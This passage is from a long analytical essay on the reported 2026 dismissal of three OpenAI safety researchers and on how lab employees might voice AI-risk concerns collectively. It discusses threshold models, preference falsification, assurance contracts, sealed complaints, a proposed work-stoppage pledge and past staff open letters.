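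OpenAI answered that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. The company described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

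### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling or which rule it believes they broke, and the researchers say it hasn't told them in writing either. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved tool but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. An employer can have good reasons for saying so little, since it may face a lawsuit and a full explanation might reveal the secret it was trying to protect, but a company with a weak case would also say very little.

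The researchers can't prove their account either. They say they never passed confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters. At least some of the messages that might have settled the question have been deleted. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but deleting them also removed evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

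It looks suspicious that all three worked on safety, but the investigators suspected a leak to a safety researcher, so most of the people they examined would have been safety researchers whatever the company thought of dissent. The earlier friction is better evidence of a grudge. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property. But there had been a real leak about a valuable design, and OpenAI had let all three criticise the company in public for some time.

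The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated staff in other departments, such as sales or engineering, who used disappearing messages with outsiders. The official reason would look sincere if the company had dismissed them too, and like a pretext if they had kept their jobs. Balesni seems unsure of the motive. He wrote that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep".

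### Secrets and critics who kept their jobs

Labs do have secrets worth stealing. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access like that of its own employees, except to model architectures, because it thinks they are likely to leak.

That exception is awkward for safety, because a model's architecture largely determines whether people can read its reasoning. A researcher who thinks a new design is dangerous can hardly explain why to an outside expert without describing the design. Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal before sharing it. A security team and a safety researcher might disagree in good faith about how much a reader as expert as Greenblatt could still infer from such a document.

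OpenAI doesn't dismiss everyone who criticises it. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter calling for slower development, and there has been no report of mass dismissals. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in September that AI companies needed to "slow down". At Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, and Hubinger was just as blunt at Anthropic.

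Most of these statements were fairly safe by the time people made them. Altman told staff that same week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so Steele was asking for something her chief executive had already accepted in principle. Criticism that the leadership rejects, such as Korbak's general unhappiness with the company, is a better test of OpenAI's tolerance. Korbak kept his job after voicing that criticism, and then lost it for a reason OpenAI has not fully explained.

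In the cases of Aschenbrenner, Labenz and the three researchers, someone had been talking privately to outsiders. Stating an alarming opinion in public seems much less risky than discussing one's work with an outsider. That would make sense if labs care mostly about secrets, but also if they want to punish critics and find a breach of confidentiality the easiest reason to defend.

### What has happened since

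On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, as Constantin reports. They wanted answers by 13 November. No reply seems to have become public, and none of the three appears to have sued. California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record, and the state's attorney general complained of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That accusation does not explain why the company dismissed the three researchers.

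The three had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other assessors: Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but the agreements fall well short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get no access to Slack, where staff talk to each other, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

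The terms of Apollo's assessment of OpenAI matter most to staff who are afraid to speak out. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may talk to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The assessors can ask to speak to more people, and they can say publicly if OpenAI declines to confirm something they learned from staff. But an employee can't use them to report a problem quietly, because OpenAI would find out at the start.

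The company could defend this as ordinary security, because without some such rule any employee could pass secrets to a visitor. Wang said in October that she worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These terms give staff reason to be afraid, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

### How a justified dismissal can silence people

Even if each of the three committed a serious breach that OpenAI can't describe in public, their colleagues don't know that. They saw the company dismiss three critics on the same afternoon with a vague explanation, and they have to judge their own risk from that.

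Take an employee who thought there was a 10% chance that the company punishes dissent. She reckons that a company like that would have a 30% chance of dismissing critics in this way in a given year. An honest company would have a 10% chance, because real breaches happen and lawyers advise saying little about them. After the dismissals, the chance that she works for a company that punishes dissent is

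(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.25

Her suspicion has risen from 10% to 25%. She still thinks OpenAI is probably honest, and in this example she is right.

That can be enough to silence her. Suppose she has $1.5 million in unvested shares, and a company that punishes dissent would have a 20% chance of dismissing her if she spoke up. Before the dismissals, speaking carried a 2% risk of losing the shares, an expected cost of $30,000. Now the risk is 5% and the expected cost is $75,000. If she would give up $50,000 to say what she thinks, she would have spoken in September but will keep quiet in November, even though nobody has threatened her. The numbers are invented, but her expected cost rises as long as vague dismissals of critics are more likely at a bad company than at a good one.

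Unclear rules add to this fear, because staff who don't know exactly which conversations are forbidden will avoid some that are allowed. Korbak and colleagues say that conduct which was normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next, leaving everyone "guessing where the line is". OpenAI disputes this and says its policies are clear, but staff who believe the researchers' account will act as if the rules had changed. Mowshowitz therefore treats clear written rules on contact with outside safety groups as an early test of OpenAI's intentions. The company could publish such rules without revealing anything about the three researchers.

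The evidence so far that staff have gone quiet is weak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but his account is secondhand and he has a stake in the dispute. Mowshowitz notes that people inside OpenAI did not comment at all on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would an instruction from the legal department or a feeling that it was none of their business. Comparing the number of internal safety reports, or of staff contacts with outside evaluators, before and after 1 October would provide much better evidence.

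### Counting opinions when some people are afraid

Anyone who counts public opinions by employer has to guess what most staff think, because most haven't spoken publicly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 60 have publicly called for a slowdown and 40 have publicly opposed one. Support among all staff could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 900 favour a slowdown.

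Narrowing the range means estimating how willing each side is to speak. With odds in place of percentages, the correction is simple:

true odds = observed odds × (share of opponents who speak ÷ share of supporters who speak)

Among staff who speak, supporters of a slowdown outnumber opponents 60 to 40 here. If supporters are half as likely to speak as opponents, the true ratio is 120 to 40, and 75% of staff support a slowdown. If opponents are instead half as likely to speak, because they work among people who would think them reckless, the ratio is 60 to 80 and support is 43%. A plausible difference in willingness to speak is enough to turn a majority into a minority, and nobody has measured that difference at any lab.

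The correction will also differ between companies and won't stay the same for long. Staff at OpenAI had more reason to be nervous after 1 October than staff at Anthropic, so a difference between the two companies in November might reflect the dismissals and not what people believe. A few weeks earlier, Coxon's resignation had probably made staff more willing to speak. The number of public warnings counted in August, September and November could therefore rise and fall without anyone changing their mind.

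The dismissals may also change what staff say more than how many speak. If staff conclude that employers tolerate broad opinions but not private conversations with outside experts, they can keep writing that AI might kill everyone, and a count of opinions would change little. But they would stop telling evaluators which test failed or which new design worries them, and outsiders need that information to judge whether the broad opinions are right.

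## How signing together lowers the risk to each signer

An employee who is afraid to criticise her company alone may do it if enough colleagues join her. A company can easily dismiss one critic, but dismissing hundreds would disrupt its work and make the news. American labour law also protects some joint action that it wouldn't protect if one person acted alone.

### Dividing the risk

Suppose a company can punish only m of the n people who signed a letter, and it picks them at random. Each signer's risk is then m/n. If m is three, the risk is 23% for a letter with 13 signers, like *A Right to Warn*, and 0.2% for one with 1,386.

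Take the employee in the earlier example, who had $1.5 million in unvested shares and would give up $50,000 to say what she thinks. Signing with 12 others has an expected cost of about $346,000, so she keeps quiet. Signing with 1,385 others has an expected cost of about $3,200, so she signs. The smallest letter she would join has

m × possible loss ÷ value of speaking = 3 × $1,500,000 ÷ $50,000 = 90 signers

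A colleague who feels just as strongly but has only $150,000 in unvested shares would sign a letter that already had nine signatures. Equity can therefore affect who speaks first, even among people who agree completely about AI.

The formula treats m as fixed. That is reasonable for dismissals, since the company loses a worker each time, but other punishments do the company less harm. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes how the Los Angeles police used to give officers who reported misconduct "freeway therapy", a transfer to a post far from home. If a lab quietly denied promotion to a tenth of all signers, each would face a 10% risk whether 13 people signed or 1,386.

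Companies also have no reason to choose their targets at random. If a company picked all three from the 10 people who organised a letter, each organiser would face a 30% risk and the other 1,376 signers would face none. Adding another thousand names wouldn't lower the organisers' risk. If the company instead picked from 100 junior signers, because they are the easiest to replace, each would face a 3% risk, about 14 times the average. Ayres and Unkovic make a similar point about harassment complaints, where the first accuser may suffer more than the others even if many follow. So adding signers mostly protects ordinary signers, and a letter still needs a few people who will accept a much larger risk. Outsiders can take on some of that risk by organising the letter themselves.

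### Thresholds

The employee who wants 90 signers will sign only after 89 other people have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold, the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he thought the idea also applied to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with tenure would.

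If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join because everyone else would need at least two people to have acted already.

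The two groups are almost identical, yet a journalist would probably call the first a crowd of radicals and the second respectable people with one troublemaker. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does. Likewise, if 100 people sign a letter at one lab and one person signs at another, staff at the two labs may still have nearly the same opinions.

Chance can have the same effect. Granovetter imagined a large city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% was equally common, and crowds of 100 people drawn from it at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so nobody would act. In another 14%, one person would act and nobody would follow. About half the crowds would therefore stop at zero or one person, although they all came from the same city.

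The result also holds for a less artificial spread of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 people out of 100. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people acted. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone did. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit him with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

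Friends also influence whether someone joins. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% is still waiting. She knows 20 of the people there, 15 of whom have joined. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, it feels to her as though 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5%, so she joins. A letter might therefore spread quickly through a close safety team but go no further. But friends who hold back also count double. When Granovetter added friendships to the crowd in which everybody had joined, the most common outcome in most of his simulations was a single participant.

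Nobody seems to have measured lab staff's thresholds, so the model can't predict how many would sign a given letter. But it explains why very few might sign even if most wanted to.

### Opinions that people hide

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained where they might come from. He distinguished what people would choose in a secret ballot from what they say in public, and called saying something different in public "preference falsification".

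In Kuran's model, people deciding what to say consider their reputation, which depends on how many others are publicly on each side, and their integrity, because it is unpleasant to say something you don't believe. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, since one voice hardly matters. As open opposition grows, joining it does less harm to a person's reputation, until that harm is easier to bear than continuing to pretend. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* identifies that point as Kuran's "revolutionary threshold". The $50,000 that the employee would give up to speak her mind is, in effect, the price she puts on her integrity.

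A hated government can look secure until just before it falls if enough people pretend to support it. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never*, a later article on the revolutions of 1989, Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their feelings so well that they misled even themselves about the chance of a successful uprising.

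Labs differ from dictatorships in that their staff already discuss the dangers of AI in private, so they probably know a good deal about what their colleagues believe. They are less likely to know how many of those colleagues would sign a joint statement.

People can also pretend to support a cause once it becomes popular. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as his victory became more likely. In a lab where most people had signed a letter, refusing would stand out, so some staff would sign without agreeing. The first signatures are therefore better evidence of belief than the last, and a letter with 1,000 names isn't necessarily 10 times as informative as one with 100.

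### Signing on condition that others do

A conditional pledge can work in the group that stopped at one person. Suppose someone everybody trusts collects signatures in secret and promises to publish them only if there are at least 50. Each signer then knows that her name will be published only alongside at least 49 others. Exactly 50 people in the group have a threshold of 49 or less: one at 0, two at 2, and one at each number from 3 to 49. All of them sign, and the names are published. The person with threshold 50 then signs openly, followed by the person with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have signed.

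The effect is just as large when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, only about four people would act in the open, but about 98 would sign a sealed pledge with a trigger of 50.

The organiser has to choose the trigger without knowing anyone's threshold. A trigger of three would have been enough for the first group, but in other groups it might expose three signers without anyone else joining them. Signers would be better protected by a trigger of 90, but it might never be met.

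### Assurance contracts

Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract and have mostly studied it as a way to fund things that benefit everyone. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) considered neighbours who want a streetlight. Each contributes as much as they like, and everyone gets their money back if the total falls short of the cost. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the neighbours will buy the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs, provided they choose sensibly in a sense the paper defines precisely. But the proof assumes that each neighbour knows how much the light is worth to the others, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. It would be even stronger for lab staff who hide what they think.

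In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) distinguishes two reasons why people don't contribute. They may fear that their effort will be wasted because too few others join, or they may hope to benefit from other people's work without contributing. His example is a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The table shows how one resident fares under different rules.

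| Rule | Resident's choice | If others don't help | If others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Help | −100 | 900 |
| No promise | Don't help | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | Don't help | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Don't help | 0 | 0 |

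If work starts only once enough residents agree to help, nobody's effort is wasted, but a selfish resident still does better by letting others build the dike. Requiring everyone to agree removes that temptation, but then a single refusal stops the dike from being built and the town floods. Even under that rule, nobody agreeing is still a stable outcome. If agreeing takes a little trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect the plan to fail will stay at home, which causes it to fail.

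Like the second rule, a conditional letter from lab staff protects signers from standing alone, but a worried employee might still prefer that her colleagues sign without her. Kuran's idea of integrity suggests that this temptation is weaker for letters than for dikes, because someone else's signature doesn't satisfy a person's own wish to speak honestly.

To solve the remaining problem, Tabarrok proposes that if the contract fails, the people who agreed to it get a bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a person asked to pay $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If his donation decides whether the project goes ahead, he gains $20 by donating. If too few others donate, he gets the bonus, so agreeing is better for him either way. Cato Unbound also reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased contributions.

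The bonus would be a bad idea for a letter about AI risk. Staff who received money for signing would have a new financial tie, and critics could say they had signed for the bonus. The bonus also doesn't guarantee success when people don't know what others want. In one of Tabarrok's examples, a large group's private values are spread evenly. The contract that earns its organiser the most needs about half the group to accept, and it succeeds only half the time.

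### Sealed complaints

An information escrow holds statements until enough people have submitted them, just as an assurance contract holds money until enough people have paid. Ayres and Unkovic proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where victims may be willing to support an accusation but not to make the first one. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted third party, who passes it to the authorities only after receiving, say, one or two more against the same person.

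A depositor doesn't know whether anyone else has complained. This protects her and makes the complaints more credible, because later accusers can't be copying the first. Similarly, if three engineers at a lab separately described the same failed test, that would be much better evidence than one public warning followed by two people who agreed with it. Staff who doubt their own judgement could also learn that others had been alarmed by the same thing.

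Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university with and without an escrow. The escrow raised the average chance that a professor who harassed students would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But for professors who had harassed only one student, it lowered the chance by 5%, because some victims who would have complained openly used the escrow instead and no second complaint arrived. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how large it would be in practice.

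Labs would face the same trade-off. A researcher willing to speak alone might instead put her warning in an escrow, where it could stay forever if nobody else had noticed the danger. This would be particularly harmful if only she had seen the evidence. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors go public alone at any time.

They also suggest escrows for whistleblowers, including some that release information to newspapers. They don't expect an escrow to end unofficial retaliation, but they think it would make patterns of misconduct easier to prove. An escrow also wouldn't change trade secret law. Staff could deposit opinions fairly safely, but a lab might treat depositing confidential test results with an outside escrow as a leak, even if the escrow never released them.

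### A pledge to stop work

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests using a conditional pledge for something that demands much more of researchers than signing a letter. They would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

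The author was inspired by biologists who, according to the post, agreed to halt their own work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The author acknowledges many differences between the two fields, including that AI lab staff work for competing companies, which can assign the work to someone else.

The plan would start with a survey asking lab staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge, which values of N and K they would accept, and what stops them from signing. If enough were interested, a secure website would collect pledges under real names and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab, such as 27 at one and 98 at another. The author hopes these totals would show the public how many researchers were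 willing to make a sacrifice and warn pledgers when a stoppage was close.

The totals would have disadvantages too. Later pledgers would see how many people had already pledged, so their pledges would be less independent than sealed complaints. Companies could also watch the numbers rise and pressure staff before the names came out.

A low total would also be weak evidence that signers would make a sacrifice. If a researcher thinks the pledge has a 1% chance of taking effect, and stopping work would cost her $100,000, the expected cost of pledging is only $1,000. The author argues that even failure would strengthen the case for government action, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and the industry can't regulate itself. But people might refuse to sign because they distrust the website or think the risk is small. If success and failure both support regulation, the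 pledge can't test whether regulation is needed.

The condition is also very hard to meet because it has to hold at every lab. The author's provisional list has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be a 21% chance that all seven did. If the two Chinese labs had only a 10% chance each, the combined chance would fall to 0.3%. In practice, success at one lab would probably encourage staff at others, so the real chance would be higher, but the lab with the most reluctant staff could still block the whole pledge.

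Researchers at Chinese labs could face closer government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. The author asks whether a version without them would still be worthwhile. With the same invented numbers, leaving them out would raise the chance of success to 33%, but Alibaba and DeepSeek could then continue at full speed.

The website would also have to check, without alerting the employer, that each person worked at a lab, and the author doubts that a work email address can be verified without risk. The survey has the same problem, and would probably also need approval from a research ethics board. The list of names would be sensitive, and after OpenAI's leak investigation, some people might not trust any website with their names.

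Staff on work visas would take a larger risk. According to figures cited in the post, about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some are now citizens or permanent residents. H-1B workers generally have up to 60 days to stay after losing a job, so one dismissed on the first day of a three-month stoppage could lose the right to stay before it ended.

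The proposal would let people withdraw, particularly if they change employer. That is fair, but people might also withdraw when the total got close to N and the risk became real. Nothing would force those who remained to keep their promise to stop work for three months. This is a basic difference from an assurance contract or a sealed letter, where the organiser already holds the money or the signature, because people can't hand over three months of not working in advance.

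If the 50 people who signed the sealed pledge above had instead promised to walk out, one broken promise could send most of them back to work. If the person with threshold 10 stays at work, the person who needed 49 others has only 48 and goes back. The person who needed 48 then has only 47 and goes back too, and so on, until just 10 people are still out.

In the comments, one reader objected that less trustworthy labs would catch up during a stoppage. The reader cited an index of AI capabilities on which the best model scored 160 and Meta's best scored 155. The leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so the gap was a little over four months. Allowing for release dates, the reader estimated that the less trusted labs were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI. The author agreed that the second tier was close behind, and pointed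 out that the plan already included Meta and xAI.

That only partly answers the objection, because the pledge would take effect once N people at each lab had signed, and everyone else could keep working. If 100 of 1,000 researchers stopped at one lab and 100 of 300 at another, the first would lose a tenth of its researchers and the second a third. The reader also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs needed their researchers for now, but conceded that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

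## What joint letters and pledges by lab staff have shown

Nobody seems to have tried a sealed pledge at a frontier lab, but staff have signed ordinary joint letters, three of which drew hundreds of signatures.

| | OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The board should resign and bring back Sam Altman | Google and OpenAI should refuse certain military uses | The US government should help develop ways to pace AI |
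| Signatures | More than 700 | 957 by 4 March | 1,386 |
| Share of staff | Over 90% | Probably under 2% at OpenAI, less at Google | About 4% across three labs on the first evening |
| Anonymous signers | Few, if any | About half, early on | Few, if any |
| Identity checks | Colleagues passed it round inside the company | Organisers confirmed that signers were current staff | Method not reported, but names and employers are public |
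| Management | Senior executives signed, against the board | No endorsement | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| What followed | Altman returned within five days | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon | Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord |

The 2023 letter had the fewest names, yet it is the only one whose signers clearly got what they asked for.

### The letter that brought Altman back

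On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later staff threatened in a joint letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Altman came back, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

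Staff had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports said the sale was in doubt without Altman. An employee hoping to sell $1 million of shares had a strong reason to want him back, whatever she thought of him or of AI. Staff may also have been loyal to Altman, or afraid that the company would fall apart. All these were reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much each one mattered.

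Some people may have signed under pressure. Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pushed by colleagues to sign, and that many did not want to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that staff had feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. She had voted to remove him, so she has an interest in doubting that staff sincerely supported him. But people can feel this kind of pressure without being threatened, because once 700 of 770 have signed, anyone with a staff list can work out who the other 70 are.

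A signature on a joint letter can reveal little about why the person signed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Three days later he signed the letter demanding that the directors, himself included, resign. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may only have wanted to keep the company together.

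The threat worked partly because the board could meet the demand at once and couldn't run the company without its staff. Microsoft's job offer also made the threat believable, because signers could have quit without losing their income. Staff who signed the two later letters had neither advantage.

### Google and OpenAI staff against the Pentagon

The February letter grew out of the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an ultimatum on 24 February that expired on the 27th, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup*. The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and some of their staff suspected it was playing the companies off against each other. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, these employees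 asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing both uses.

Staff at each company could have feared that the other would give in first. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them as writing, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They were trying to create what game theorists call common knowledge, where everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Private objections don't create it, however many there are, because no objector can count on the others.

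The public list of signatures more than quadrupled within about a week. An early count in The Decoder had nearly 50 names from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, and Kim (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo's report *우리는 분열하지 않는다*, put the total at 957 by 4 March. Granovetter's model predicts this kind of growth when many people are waiting for others to go first. But more staff also learned of the letter from news coverage, and the dispute got worse during those days, so thresholds may not explain the growth.

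When Engadget counted, about half of the signers had withheld their names, about the same share as in *A Right to Warn*. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, had confirmed that all the signers were current employees. Anonymous signers therefore had to trust the organisers with their identities, and readers had to trust the organisers' count. Many anonymous signers were presumably afraid, though not necessarily of their employer. They were criticising the government during its dispute with Anthropic, and foreign staff had their visas to consider.

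OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Kim reports that when critics said the military might use OpenAI's models to monitor civilians, the company wrote a ban on domestic surveillance into its policy. The letter may have contributed to the ban, but so may the public criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that staff from both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

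Google took longer to sign, and its staff tried several times to stop it. More than 100 AI employees had already written to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, The Decoder reports. In April, hundreds of AI researchers asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, lobbied internally. He recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic and that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, but Google then quietly signed a deal.

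Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when their protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, led the company to publish a commitment limiting military uses of its AI. Google later removed that commitment without announcing it. A source quoted by Fortune (2026) said the company had also learnt to make protest harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If so, a smaller protest in 2026 could reflect fewer places to organise rather than less interest.

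Some staff responded by seeking more formal power. DeepMind employees in London voted to unionise in May and gave Google 10 working days to recognise two unions voluntarily or agree to mediated talks. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). One demand was that Google restore the commitment it had removed. Unlike the signatories of a letter, a recognised union could keep negotiating over such a promise.

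### The letter that two companies endorsed

Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a milder request, addressed to the government rather than their employers. They asked the United States to back international work on the technology and governance that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI itself. They said that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

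The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, though news reports often said they had, as in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wrote that he didn't know whether or when slower development would be necessary, only that there had to be a plan for it.

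The list of signers included much of the industry's research leadership:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his fellow co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann.
- OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who works for the OpenAI Foundation, also signed.
- Meta: Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI lab, and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research.
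- Google: Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, a vice-president for AI safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more guarded, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold.

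The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the remark but doesn't explain which words OpenAI changed or whether it asked for a weaker text. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had also supported the project. The final text therefore isn't a pure record of what staff wanted to say, and may be a compromise between staff, campaigners and at least one employer.

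The mild wording probably attracted signers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz credits the drafters' choices to ask for preparation rather than action, to write "pacing" rather than "pause", and to leave out the full extent of the danger. People who think catastrophe is unlikely could sign, as could people who expect it within five years. This made the letter more useful politically, but a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is.

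Staff had been passing the letter around privately, and most signers joined before the public had seen it. Stan (2026) reports 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day of publication, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's website showed 1,171 soon afterwards, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and the total eventually reached 1,386, so about 82% of the eventual signers had joined by the first evening. Collecting names privately can protect early signers much as a sealed pledge does, though there is no sign that the organisers promised to wait for a particular number.

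### How large a share of staff signed

Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that 8% to 10% of frontier lab staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of signers on the evening of publication and took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Lab | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
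| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are lower than Wang's guess everywhere except Anthropic. Late signers don't make up the difference, since the later figure of 394 signers from OpenAI is still only 3.8% of the same headcount. But LinkedIn counts everyone who names the company as an employer, including sales staff and lawyers, and Wang may have meant only researchers. If half of the 26,259 do technical work and all the signers came from that half, the share would be 8.3%, within her range. Nobody has published the breakdown needed to check this.

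The Google figure is the least reliable. The headcount is evidently DeepMind's, since Google as a whole employs many times more people, but some of the 199 signers may work elsewhere in Google. If so, the share at DeepMind is below 1.9%.

*We Will Not Be Divided* drew a smaller share of staff. Anadolu Agency counted more than 90 signers from OpenAI and more than 600 from Google. Even if OpenAI had half as many employees in February as LinkedIn listed in July, 90 would be about 1.7% of them. Anyone at Google could sign, and 600 people are well under 1% of its workforce.

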